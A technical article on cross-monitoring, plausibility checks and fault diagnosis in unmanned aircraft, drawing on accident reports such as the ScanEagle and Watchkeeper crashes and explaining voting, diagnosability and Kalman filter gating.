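# Cross-monitoring, plausibility checking and abductive diagnosis in unmanned aircraft

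## Why an unmanned aircraft needs an independent check

Cross-monitoring, plausibility checking and abductive diagnosis are ways to catch wrong readings or decisions on an unmanned aircraft in flight. In cross-monitoring, separate channels or modules check one another's outputs. A channel is one complete path from input to output that performs a function. A plausibility check tests whether an output could be true, given physics, other sensors, maps, rules or context. Abductive diagnosis means reasoning back from an odd observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. On a crewed aircraft, much of this work falls to the pilot, who can look out of the window and distrust an instrument. An unmanned aircraft instead needs a monitor, which is a component that observes another component and checks whether its behaviour is acceptable.

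### An accident in Queensland

On 9 January 2019, a crew of four launched a ScanEagle X200, a fixed-wing aircraft of about 23 kg, on a planned four-hour survey flight near Woleebee Creek in Queensland. It hit the ground less than four minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Collision with terrain involving an Insitu ScanEagle X200 unmanned aircraft system* (2019) attributes the crash to grease and a piece of O-ring that had partly blocked the pitot tube, a forward-facing probe that senses the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot calculates airspeed from that pressure and the static pressure from ports on the aircraft's sides.

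The target airspeed was 53 knots. After launch the calculated airspeed reached 70 knots, and the autopilot pitched the nose up sharply to slow the aircraft down. The true airspeed was too low for that attitude, so the airflow separated from the wing's upper surface and the wing stalled, losing lift. The aircraft fell 579 feet in 12 seconds before it recovered by itself. For about 80 seconds its nose rose and fell while the airspeed reading swung by up to 30 knots. Another false jump in the reading caused a second stall, and the aircraft fell 778 feet before recovering about 150 feet above the ground. It climbed again, but some 30 seconds later it stalled for the third time, only 591 feet above the ground. The impact destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody.

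The ground control station detected the first stall as it happened and displayed the stall/spin checklist to the pilots. The ground crew, who could still see the aircraft, also called out the stall over their headsets. The airspeed failure alert came only at about the time the aircraft recovered from that stall. The pilot flying turned to the airspeed checklist, which activates other autopilot control laws to counter the false reading, and was still working through it when the aircraft, by then out of the ground crew's sight, stalled again.

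Signs of trouble had also appeared before launch. During a pressure test of the pitot system, the airspeed reading crept up by about 10 knots. When the ground crew released the pressure, the pilot flying remarked that the reading was slow to fall. The checklist gave this as a sign of blockage, but the crew member who heard the remark did not know that. Later, while everyone was outside for a briefing, the ground station's self-check showed airspeed rising and altitude falling while the aircraft stood still. The software did not flag the anomaly or latch it (keep the warning up until someone cleared it), so the pilots returned to a screen that looked normal.

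This sequence raises three questions: whether the output is believable, what would explain it if it is not, and what the aircraft should do about it. On the X200, the answers came late and in an awkward order. The first alert was for the effect, a stall, and a stall checklist does nothing about the sensor that will cause the next one. A remedy for that sensor existed, but the crew had no reason to use it until they knew the cause.

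The first question could have been easy to answer. Surface wind that morning was about 6 knots, and the ground station had the aircraft's GPS position. In level flight, airspeed and ground speed can differ by no more than the wind speed, so a much larger difference suggests a false reading. The check needs a margin because wind is often stronger higher up and the comparison is less accurate in a steep climb. It would also have been independent of this fault, since grease in a pitot tube does not affect a GPS receiver.

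### From sensor to actuator

The X200's pilots had no control yoke and instead sent position, altitude and airspeed commands to the autopilot. A chain of components then had to carry out those commands. Schirmer (2026) describes a typical chain in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis from the German Aerospace Center. A GPS receiver supplies position, and an inertial unit supplies rotation and orientation. A graph-search algorithm plans a trajectory to the target, and a controller generates the actuator commands that keep the aircraft on it. More autonomous aircraft add perception, usually a neural network that finds landing spots or obstacles in camera images.

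A monitor can attach at any of these points. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, gives examples of checks that fit each stage, as does later work by Schirmer.

| Stage | What it does | A check that fits there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure pressure, position, rotation, distance | The lidar, a laser range sensor, gives at least one valid measurement every second |
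| State estimation | Merges readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude | Acceleration summed over one second matches the change in velocity |
| Perception | Recognises objects and landing sites | A candidate landing site stays in track for three seconds before it counts as an alternative |
| Planning | Chooses the route | The battery holds enough charge to reach the target |
| Control | Turns the route into commands | The aircraft gains altitude within three seconds of a command to climb |
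| Actuators | Move the control surfaces and drive the propeller | Feedback confirms a commanded position within two seconds |

The row a check sits in affects which problems it can catch. The X200's controller would probably have passed a test of whether the aircraft obeyed its commands, because the nose went up when the autopilot commanded it to. The problem was upstream of the controller, and a check at the state-estimation stage had a better chance of catching it, since a rapid 30-knot rise in airspeed should also show up as acceleration.

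Schirmer also sorts checks by scope, from a single item such as a sensor, through systems and the whole aircraft, up to the mission and the operation. A typical operation-level check is a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. Schirmer uses this scheme because engineers tend to monitor parts one at a time, which leaves nobody with a picture of the whole.

The monitor can run on the aircraft's main computer or on separate hardware. Running on the main computer gives it direct access to internal data and a shared clock with the functions it monitors. On separate hardware, it keeps running if the main computer crashes, and its own failure doesn't affect the main computer, but it has less data and must synchronize its timing. Its output can drive an actuator directly or go to another computer that selects the response.

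### Faults, errors and alarms

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. On the X200 the debris was the fault, the figure of 70 knots inside the autopilot was the error, and the loss of controlled flight was the failure. A fault stays dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never cause a failure. A monitor has to detect an error before it causes a failure. On the X200 there was little time to do this, because the airspeed was erratic from launch and the first stall came about a minute later.

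Control engineers define these terms differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a failure as a permanent loss of a required function and treats an intermittent irregularity as only a malfunction. The first two stalls would then count as malfunctions. The computing definition is more useful for a low-flying aircraft, because a few seconds without the function can be enough to lose the aircraft.

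Monitors can also go wrong, either by failing to report a fault (a missed detection) or by reporting one that does not exist (a false alarm). Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a study of a monitor for road vehicles, states the aim as increasing safety without reducing availability, which means intervening only when necessary. In the air, an unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous, for instance if it releases a parachute over a road.

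The X200 shows how the trade-off can arise from an ordinary design decision. Its ground station had an alarm for an airspeed error beyond the launch limit, but the software disabled that alarm during the pre-flight pitot checks. The ATSB report doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the pressure test deliberately raises the airspeed reading, so the alarm would have sounded every time. Disabling it prevented a predictable false alarm but made a missed detection possible. After the accident, the manufacturer planned a latching alarm for on-ground checks.

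A monitor also needs something to compare against. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Oregon after incorrect altitude indications, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Both had shut down in mid-air at more than 200 feet. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* relays a Bloomberg report that faulty lidar readings had registered as a landing, and that Amazon had removed the "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed touchdown on earlier models. Amazon disputes the reporting, and the accounts conflict on whether rain affected the sensors. If the description of the switches is right, removing them clearly took away a form of cross-monitoring, because a faulty lidar reading could not have triggered them.

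### What testing cannot settle

Thorough testing beforehand could nearly make monitors unnecessary for very simple software, but not for software that processes camera images. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test rig that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could test every combination of three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags (27 bits, or about 134 million cases) within a day. The same machine would need roughly 57 million years to test every combination of eight greyscale pixels (64 bits), and a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels or more.

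Sampling the inputs does not rescue the argument when the safety target is very strict. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a test must run to measure a given failure rate. With n units on test, replaced as they fail, the expected time to see r failures is

D = μ × r / n

where μ is the mean time to failure. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission makes μ about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would then take about 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000, and a single failure is very thin statistical evidence.

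That target applies to systems on which lives depend, and many drones do not need to meet it. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a camera drone that crashes once every thousand hours. The aircraft is not safe by certification standards, but the operation may be if it flies only over unpopulated land. At that rate, by Butler and Finelli's formula, ten drones should produce a failure after about 100 hours, which is a practical test. So the rarity of failures makes testing impractical only where a crash could kill people.

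Two other limits apply to cheap and expensive drones alike. Testing a design reveals little about damage or dirt in one particular airframe, and the X200's autopilot was working as its designers intended, but with a false number. Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every run of a mathematical model, covers more, but Schirmer notes that it scales badly once the model has to include continuous physical motion. A monitor has a much smaller job because it checks only the flight in progress. However, it can report a problem only once the problem has detectable effects, and the aircraft then needs enough time and height to respond.

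Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data, strengthen the case for monitoring. Developers often choose a neural network because nobody can fully specify the task, which leaves testers without a complete standard to test against. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study runway detection in camera images in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add that such networks degrade on unforeseen inputs and are often overconfident when they are wrong. A network can even fail on images that resemble its training data, so keeping the aircraft in familiar conditions helps but does not guarantee a correct output.

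### From anomaly to cause

Detection establishes that something is wrong. In the IFAC vocabulary, isolation means determining the kind of fault and its location, while identification means determining its size and how it changes over time. Diagnosis covers both isolation and identification. The X200's airspeed alert detected a fault and isolated it coarsely. It pointed to the airspeed system but did not distinguish, for example, a blocked probe from a pinched tube inside the camera turret.

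Getting from the alert to the debris takes abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes it from the two better-known kinds of inference, and airspeed can illustrate all three:

- Deduction: every X200 with a blocked pitot tube gives unreliable airspeed, and this one has a blocked tube, so its airspeed is unreliable. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be.
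- Induction: suppose nine in ten past airspeed alerts in a fleet came from blocked tubes. The next one probably will too. The inference rests on frequencies alone.
- Abduction: the airspeed reading climbs while the aircraft stands still. A blockage would explain that better than the alternatives, so the tube is probably blocked.

The crew's difficulty before launch was partly abductive, because a slow rise in airspeed had a possible harmless explanation. The ground crew had pressurised the system, and the turret was moving for part of the test. The investigators later had to choose between explanations too. A moving turret could pinch the tubes, but crash damage prevented them from testing this directly. The recorded airspeed was erratic from launch, before the turret was unlocked, which fits a blockage but not pinching by a moving turret. The ATSB settled on the blockage and left open whether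 the turret had also interfered.

New evidence can overturn an abductive conclusion even when all the earlier evidence stands, so an aircraft that acts on such a conclusion should be able to withdraw it. The best explanation on a list may also be false because the true one is missing, a problem the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". For example, diagnostic software that lists only sensor faults will attribute the effects of a downdraught to a faulty sensor.

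Some unmanned-aircraft software already reasons in this way. In *An ASP-Based Architecture for Autonomous UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (2014), each aircraft looks for unobserved events that would explain what it observes. If it unexpectedly loses radio contact, one possible explanation is that a radio node has broken.

The next step, called "abductive feedback" here although that is not a standard engineering term, is to use an inferred cause to change the values the system's software treats as true, its sensing or its behaviour. For a blocked pitot tube, that could mean marking the airspeed as invalid, estimating speed from GPS and wind instead, and switching to control laws that do not rely on the tube. A wrong diagnosis would make the system reject a good sensor. On the X200, this step depended on a pilot reading a checklist, and the aircraft ran out of height before the pilot could finish.

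## Channels that check one another

The ScanEagle in Queensland measured airspeed with one pitot tube, so its autopilot had no second airspeed reading to compare with the false one. The usual remedy is to fit several channels that perform the same function and a monitor that compares their outputs. How much the comparison reveals depends on the number of channels and on whether a single cause can affect more than one of them.

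### Two channels and a comparator

A comparator subtracts one channel's output from the other's. It raises an alarm when the difference stays above a set threshold for a set period, called the persistence time.

The comparator needs both a threshold and a persistence time because healthy sensors also disagree. Suppose that two airspeed sensors have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 knot. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 knots (the square root of 2). With a threshold of 5 knots, a healthy pair exceeds the limit in about one comparison in 2,500, which at 20 comparisons a second is a false alarm every two minutes. If the comparator waits for three exceedances in a row, the interval grows to more than 20 years, and detection is delayed by a tenth of a second. In practice, a gust or a sideslip can make the two readings differ for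 seconds at a time, so the persistence time has to be longer. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but the comparator then misses every fault smaller than the new limit.

The UK Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018) gives some real settings. Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance aircraft weighing up to 500 kg, and its limits include these:

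- **Icing:** the aircraft warns of possible icing when humidity reaches 95% and the temperature is below 2 °C for 20 seconds.
- **Tail surfaces:** a caution appears when an actuator is more than 10° from its commanded position.
- **Low airspeed:** automatic stall protection starts when airspeed falls to within 1 metre per second of the stall speed, and ends once airspeed is 3 metres per second above it. The gap keeps the protection from switching rapidly on and off.

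The icing limit does not allow for sensor error. Near freezing, the humidity sensor is accurate only to about 4.7 percentage points, so in cloud at 99% humidity it may read 94.3%, which is too low to trigger the warning. Conditions on WK042's last flight probably met the definition of possible icing, but the aircraft gave no icing warning.

Even a well-tuned comparator detects that a sensor is faulty but not which one. If one sensor reads 55 knots and the other 70, either could be wrong, so the aircraft needs a response that is safe in both cases. A car can respond by stopping, and a fixed-wing aircraft by holding a level attitude and a known safe power setting. Pilots usually avoid a stall this way when airspeed readings become unreliable. Watchkeeper's crew could not do this because the aircraft has no manual flight mode.

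### Three channels and a vote

A third channel makes isolation possible. Suppose the true airspeed is 55 knots, three sensors read 54, 55 and 70, and the threshold is 5 knots. The pairs differ by 1, 15 and 16 knots, so only the sensor reading 70 differs from both others by more than the threshold. If that lasts for the persistence time of half a second, the voter excludes that sensor and averages the other two, giving 54.5 knots.

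The autopilot still needs an airspeed during that half-second. Averaging all three sensors would give 59.7 knots, nearly 5 knots too high. Middle-value selection instead uses the middle reading, 55 knots. This limits the effect of a single bad sensor, however large its error, before the system has identified which one is bad. If the faulty sensor read 700 knots, the middle value would still be 55, while the average would be 270.

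| Readings (true airspeed 55 knots) | Result of the vote | Middle value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54, 55, 70 | Excludes the faulty sensor | 55 | 59.7 |
| 35, 55, 70 | No majority, because no two sensors agree | 55 | 53.3 |
| 55, 70, 70 | Excludes the only working sensor | 70 | 65 |

When three sensors read 35, 55 and 70, the middle value is right only because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the true airspeed. If two sensors read 70, taking the middle value and voting both give the wrong airspeed, and voting also discards the one reading that could have corrected it.

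After the voter excludes a sensor, the remaining two form a comparator, which can detect the next fault but not isolate it. The designer must decide whether an excluded sensor may rejoin the vote once it agrees with the others again. Readmitting it restores the third channel, but an intermittent blockage like the ScanEagle's could corrupt the airspeed again a few seconds later.

### A command channel and its monitor

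Channels can have different roles. In a command and monitor pair, the command channel calculates an output and drives the actuator, while the monitor channel recalculates the same output and compares the two. If they differ by more than the threshold for longer than the persistence time, the monitor disconnects the command channel. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners use flight control computers of this type.

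Like any two-channel comparator, a command-monitor pair cannot identify which channel is wrong. This does not matter if another pair is ready to take over, because both channels shut down in either case. The drawback is that a fault in the monitor can disable a working command channel.

The faults a monitor can catch depend on what it shares with the command channel. A monitor with its own processor but the same software will catch a processor fault but repeat a programming mistake. Separately written software may catch the mistake as well. But if both channels take airspeed from the same pitot tube, they will agree on a false value. On the ScanEagle, a monitor that recalculated the pitch command from an airspeed of 70 knots would have confirmed the command that stalled the aircraft.

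### When the tester may be faulty

Voting suits channels that all produce the same quantity. In a larger system, each unit may be able to check only a few of the others, and the checking unit may itself be faulty. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) use a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien devised in the late 1960s for this problem in multiprocessor computers.

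In the Preparata-Metze-Chien model, every unit is either faulty or fault-free, and each one tests a particular set of other units. Each test result is either pass or fail. The result is correct if the tester is fault-free, but may be right or wrong if the tester is faulty. The complete list of results is called the syndrome. A separate decoder looks for a set of faulty units that could have produced the syndrome.

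A system is t-diagnosable if the decoder can identify all the faulty units from any syndrome, as long as no more than t units are faulty. For a system of n units, a necessary condition is

n ≥ 2t + 1

To see why, suppose a system has only 2t units, divided into two equal halves, A and B. If all of A is faulty, its units may pass one another and fail every unit of B that they test. The healthy units in B also pass one another and fail the units of A that they test. The results could be the same if B were the faulty half instead, so the decoder cannot tell which half is faulty. The condition also explains why two airspeed sensors can reveal a fault but three are needed to isolate it, because n must be at least 3 when t = 1.

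Besides having enough units, the system must have its tests in the right places. Each unit needs at least t testers. With fewer, all of its testers could be faulty and the total would still be below the limit of t faults, so the decoder could not tell whether the unit itself was faulty too. The last condition is that, for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units must between them test more than p units outside the group. A system is t-diagnosable if and only if it meets all three conditions.

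Antonante and colleagues illustrate this with five units in a ring, where each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. The table shows the test results that three sets of faults would produce.

| Test | Only unit 1 faulty | Units 1 and 2 faulty | Units 1 and 3 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tests 2 | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| 2 tests 3 | Pass | Pass or fail | Fail |
| 3 tests 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass or fail |
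| 4 tests 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5 tests 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Suppose the decoder can assume at most one fault, and the only failed test is unit 5's test of unit 1. Either unit 5 or unit 1 must be faulty. If unit 5 were faulty, unit 4 would be healthy and would have failed it. Unit 4 passed unit 5, so unit 1 is faulty. If unit 1 also fails unit 2, unit 1 is still the faulty unit, because no other single fault explains both failures.

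The method cannot always identify two faulty units. Reading down the table, the results pass, fail, pass, pass, fail are consistent with faults in units 1 and 2, but also with faults in units 1 and 3. The decoder could identify unit 1 as faulty but could not distinguish between 2 and 3. Five units are enough for t = 2 by the first condition, but each unit in the ring has only one tester, which limits the system to t = 1. If each unit also tested the unit two places ahead, making ten tests in all, the ring would meet all three conditions for t = 2.

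Decoding is fast enough to run during operation, even for large systems. The guarantee depends on a fault-free tester always being right, but a real comparator misses errors below its threshold and sometimes raises a false alarm.

### From processors to perception

The processors in the original model are easy to compare because they all perform the same calculation, but perception modules perform different ones. Antonante and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that estimates its position from several sources. GPS and a detailed map each give an absolute position, while lidar, cameras and an inertial unit each give the car's movement since the previous measurement. At any one moment, a GPS position cannot be compared with a camera's estimate of movement.

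GPS and a camera can check each other over time, because the change between two successive GPS positions should match the movement that the camera measured in between. A diagnostic graph represents modules as points and tests as lines between them. It can include such checks if it contains a copy of the modules for each moment and tests that link one copy to the next. The added tests can make more faults identifiable, but a module that stays faulty counts as a fault in every copy, so the number of faults to identify also grows.

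Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, develop the idea into a working monitor. They represent each module and its output separately in a graph, because a monitor can often check whether an output is plausible but can rarely observe directly whether the module is working. They then infer the faults by looking for the smallest set that would explain all the test results, by calculating probabilities over the possible faults, or by using a neural network trained on examples.

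The experiments ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in the LGSVL simulator, with several realistic failures in Apollo's obstacle detection. Some of the methods identified faults more accurately than common alternatives, and in realistic scenarios the warning came early enough to stop the car before an accident. The monitors typically took less than 5 milliseconds to run, so computing time is unlikely to prevent their use on an aircraft large enough to carry such perception software.

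These results come from simulated cars, not aircraft, though the 2020 paper cites European work on automatic landing as a reason to monitor perception. The method treats each module as a black box, so nothing in it is specific to roads. But a small drone may have only one camera and one GPS receiver, and with fewer overlapping measurements the method can identify fewer faults. A fixed-wing aircraft also cannot respond to a fault by stopping. Looking for the smallest set of faults makes sense when faults are rare and independent, but when one cause disables most of the sensors, the method may wrongly identify the only healthy sensor as the faulty one.

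### When channels fail together

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. A clear example is the crash of a crewed Airbus A320, XL Airways flight 888T, off the south of France on 27 November 2008, which killed all seven people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the flight in its *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner at the end of a lease.

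Two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving during level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls when this angle is too large. The crew later tested the protection that uses the angle to prevent a stall, and they lost control of the aircraft during the test.

Both sensors had stuck in steady flight, when they would have been measuring nearly the same angle. Comparing them afterwards would therefore have shown little or no disagreement, although both were wrong as soon as the angle changed. A majority vote would have made matters worse, because two stuck sensors that agree outvote a third that moves correctly. Neither reading changed while the aircraft's speed and attitude did, which would have been the warning sign, but a comparator checks only whether readings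 agree.

### The moisture in WK042

Britain lost two Watchkeeper unmanned aircraft in Cardigan Bay in 2017. Moisture in the air-data system caused the loss of WK042 on 3 February, but not the loss of WK043 on 24 March.

WK042, which was on an icing trial, had two heated pitot probes of different designs. Each probe fed two air-data units, which gave the flight computer four pressure readings for calculating airspeed. These readings were not fully independent, because a blocked probe would make two of them wrong together, and a simple vote could then end in a tie. The computer therefore also compared the readings with a reference value that it calculated from pitch, throttle position, engine speed and air density. It disqualified readings that failed these comparisons and averaged the rest.

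If the computer disqualified all four readings, it went back to averaging all four. The software could fall back on estimated values for angle of attack and sideslip, but it always took airspeed from the pressure readings. It used its rough independent estimate of airspeed only to check the probes.

The first caution appeared at 10:39, about half an hour after take-off, and indicated that the computer had disqualified at least one reading. It cleared after 14 seconds. The instruction on the reference card was to land as soon as possible, but the commander did not treat the caution as latched and continued the trial. More cautions followed during the descent through cloud, sleet and rain. From 11:05 the aircraft's nose rose and fell about every 27 seconds. At 11:11 the computer disqualified all four readings for the first time, and at 11:15 the aircraft stalled and spun into the sea.

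The Defence Safety Authority inquiry found it highly probable that moisture had blocked the probes, through droplets entering from outside and condensation in the cooler parts of the tubes. A blockage traps pressure inside the probe. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls, so the calculated airspeed rises even if the true airspeed does not. The autopilot then raises the nose and reduces power, which prolongs the climb and raises the false reading further. When the blockage clears or the computer rejects the reading, the calculated airspeed suddenly drops, the autopilot lowers the nose and adds power, and the cycle begins again.

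Disqualifying a false reading can disturb the aircraft even when the decision is correct. If two readings correspond to 80 knots and two to 60, their average is 70. If the 80-knot pair is false, removing it instantly lowers the airspeed estimate by 10 knots, and the autopilot reacts as if the aircraft had slowed down. Changing the estimate gradually would reduce the disturbance, but the false readings would keep influencing it for longer.

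Nobody recovered WK042's flight computer, so its individual sensor readings are unknown. Two earlier Watchkeeper flights give better evidence of how the logic treated a single blocked probe:

- **Flight 164, July 2012:** moisture blocked one probe while the other worked correctly. The inquiry found no sign that the computer had disqualified the false readings, and they distorted the airspeed enough to make the aircraft pitch up and down. The designers later changed the disqualification settings.
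- **Flight 493, January 2016:** with the same settings as WK042, both probes blocked at different times and briefly together. The computer disqualified false readings and avoided wildly inaccurate airspeeds. However, it kept some readings that should have failed according to the technical note in the safety case, because the software contained further conditions that Thales, the main contractor, did not know about.

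The logic for a single blocked probe failed in 2012 and largely worked by 2016, but the organisation presenting the safety evidence did not fully understand it. The two overlapping blockages in 2016 were too short to test the logic properly. The designers had left out water traps partly because they thought it highly improbable that both probes would block at once, but the inquiry found no evidence that they had studied the likelihood. Using two probe designs reduced the risk, but both probes were still exposed to the same rain.

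WK042's flight computer could also override other commands to prevent a stall, and it did so more than 30 times in the last ten minutes. This protection used the same false airspeed readings, so it sometimes intervened unnecessarily and did nothing when the real airspeed fell below the stall speed. The inquiry concluded that a stall caused by false airspeed readings was the most likely cause of the crash, but it could not rule out that a jammed or damaged tail surface had also contributed.

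### A backup that was not ready

According to the Defence Safety Authority (2019), WK043's problem was in the flight computer itself, which had two identical sides. Side A normally flew the aircraft, while Side B processed the same inputs and stood ready to take over. A monitor circuit chose between them, and if both sides failed, a simpler backup would try to keep the aircraft straight and level.

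About 19 minutes after take-off, the monitor switched from Side A to Side B, probably because a fuse or capacitor had failed in Side A. Side B was working but still in standby, the mode for an aircraft on the ground. It sent no commands to keep the aircraft level, and WK043 dived into the sea about a minute later. An air-data warning appeared only after the switch, and the inquiry attributed it to the aircraft's attitude rather than to moisture.

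Side B was in standby because it had no data link to the ground station and had never received the take-off command. The monitor could not detect this because the regular "stay alive" signal from each side showed that the side was running but not which flight mode it was in. The simpler backup did not take over because, by the monitor's test, Side B had not failed.

The missing links had produced two fault codes before take-off, one for each of the aircraft's two data links. Crews were used to seeing these codes, and the manufacturer had advised in 2014 that either one was acceptable. It had not said whether both together were acceptable, and the combination left Side B in standby. Of 80 earlier and current flights with full data, 39 had one or both codes, and Side B was in standby on 25 of those. The aircraft had therefore flown nearly a third of the 80 flights without a usable second side,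 and nobody noticed because Side A kept working.

The inquiry recommended a redesign that would let the system check whether the redundant side is in the right mode to fly the aircraft. On WK043, such a check could have revealed the mismatch at take-off, while Side A was still in control.

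## Comparing measurements with physics

Redundant channels add weight and cost, and they can fail together, as the two stuck angle-of-attack sensors on flight 888T did. Instead of using a duplicate sensor, a monitor can compare a sensor's reading with a prediction from a model of the aircraft. Watchkeeper's flight computer did a rough version of this when it calculated a reference airspeed from pitch, throttle and engine speed. Many small unmanned aircraft make such comparisons several times a second for most of their sensors, because the software that estimates their position has to predict the readings anyway.

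### Predict, subtract and normalise

The residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. Whether a residual is suspicious depends on how accurate the measurement and the prediction normally are. A GPS position 4 metres from the prediction is suspicious if both are normally accurate to half a metre, but not if they are accurate to 5 metres. The monitor therefore divides the residual by its expected uncertainty and compares the result with a limit, called a gate.

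The usual tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's state (its position, velocity, attitude and so on) and of the uncertainty in that estimate. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains the cycle for one of the two best-known open-source autopilots. It describes a retired version of the filter, but the later versions grew out of it:

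1. The filter adds up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes to get the aircraft's attitude.
2. It uses the attitude to convert the accelerometer readings into north, east and down components, and corrects for gravity.
3. It adds up acceleration to get velocity, and velocity to get position.
4. It increases its uncertainty, because small sensor errors accumulate.
5. When a GPS position arrives, it subtracts the predicted position. In a Kalman filter, this residual is called the innovation.
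6. It corrects the state by a fraction of the innovation and reduces its uncertainty.

In symbols, the innovation ν and its expected covariance S are

ν = z − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

Here z is the measurement, x̂ is the predicted state, and H is the matrix that converts a state into the measurement it should produce (Hᵀ is its transpose). P is the covariance of the error in the predicted state, and R is the covariance of the measurement noise. The correction in step 6 adds Kν to the state, where K = PHᵀS⁻¹. The gate applies to

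d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, d² has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of values in z. For a single value, d is the number of standard deviations between measurement and prediction. A gate of three standard deviations rejects any measurement with d² above 9, which noise alone causes in 0.27% of tests. If the filter tests north and east position together, the limit on d² must be 11.8 to keep the same rate of false rejections.

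Suppose the predicted north position has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the GPS measurement has one of 0.5 metres. S is then 1.25, and its square root is 1.12 metres. A GPS position 4 metres from the prediction is 3.6 standard deviations away, so the filter rejects it. After several seconds without GPS, the prediction's standard deviation might have grown to 2 metres. The same 4-metre difference is now 1.9 standard deviations, so the filter accepts the measurement and moves its estimate 3.8 metres towards it.

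The test therefore depends on realistic values for P and R, which are hard to obtain. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) point out in *UAV-SEAD* that sensor noise changes over time and with calibration, and that manufacturers often publish only average values, if any.

### How often noise exceeds the gate

A filter that runs ten tests a second makes 36,000 an hour, and noise exceeds a three-sigma gate (three standard deviations) in about 97 of them. Discarding these good measurements does little harm because another soon follows, but 97 false alarms an hour would make a monitor useless. A persistence rule like the comparator's reduces these false alarms. If the errors are independent, the probability of five exceedances in a row is 0.0027⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which amounts to one false alarm in about 22,000 years of flight.

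The delay before an alarm depends heavily on the size of the sensor error. The table gives the average delay at ten tests a second, assuming a constant error plus independent noise.

| Constant error | Alarm on one exceedance | Alarm on five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 22,000 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.6 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2 seconds | 6 seconds |
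| 4 standard deviations | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Real errors are rarely independent from one test to the next. ArduPilot reports that barometric height innovations of around 2 metres are common during manoeuvres, because of sensor lag, inertial errors and changes in the airflow over the barometer. One of its example logs has an offset of about 1 metre that lasts for two minutes, or 1,200 tests.

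False alarms can be far more frequent than calculated if the calculation treats correlated tests as independent. Suppose noise still exceeds the gate in 0.27% of tests, but each exceedance has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next test. The 97 exceedances an hour then arrive in about ten clusters, two-thirds of which last for at least five tests. A rule that raises an alarm after five consecutive exceedances would give one false alarm in 22,000 years if the tests were independent, but here it gives about six an hour.

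Adding up evidence over time has a similar weakness. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tested a cumulative-sum detector for blade damage on 18 flights. The detector caught all 12 faulty flights, after about 21 seconds on average, but eventually raised an alarm on all six healthy ones too. A majority vote over all the time windows in a flight caught the same 12 and flagged only one healthy flight. However, the vote can't be taken until the flight is over, so it can't help that flight, and with only six healthy flights tested, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

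### Which measurements can check each other

Some checks need only one physical relation between a few quantities, but each relation gives no information or the wrong answer in some situations.

| Quantities compared | Relation | Fault it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS position and inertial sensors | A sudden change in motion needs an acceleration | A jump in GPS position | Slow GPS drift |
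| Airspeed, ground speed and wind | Airspeed is ground velocity minus wind velocity | A blocked pitot tube | A wrong wind estimate |
| Airspeed and load factor | The wing needs a minimum speed to produce the observed lift | An airspeed reading that is too low | A reading that is too high |
| Airspeed, throttle and pitch | With the nose down and extra power, the aircraft should speed up | An iced pitot tube | Climbing flight |
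| Range finder and vertical speed | Over flat ground, the distance changes at the vertical speed | A payload blocking the sensor | Sloping ground |
| Commanded and measured rotor speed | The motor should soon reach the commanded speed | A failing motor | A damaged blade that turns at the right speed but produces less thrust |

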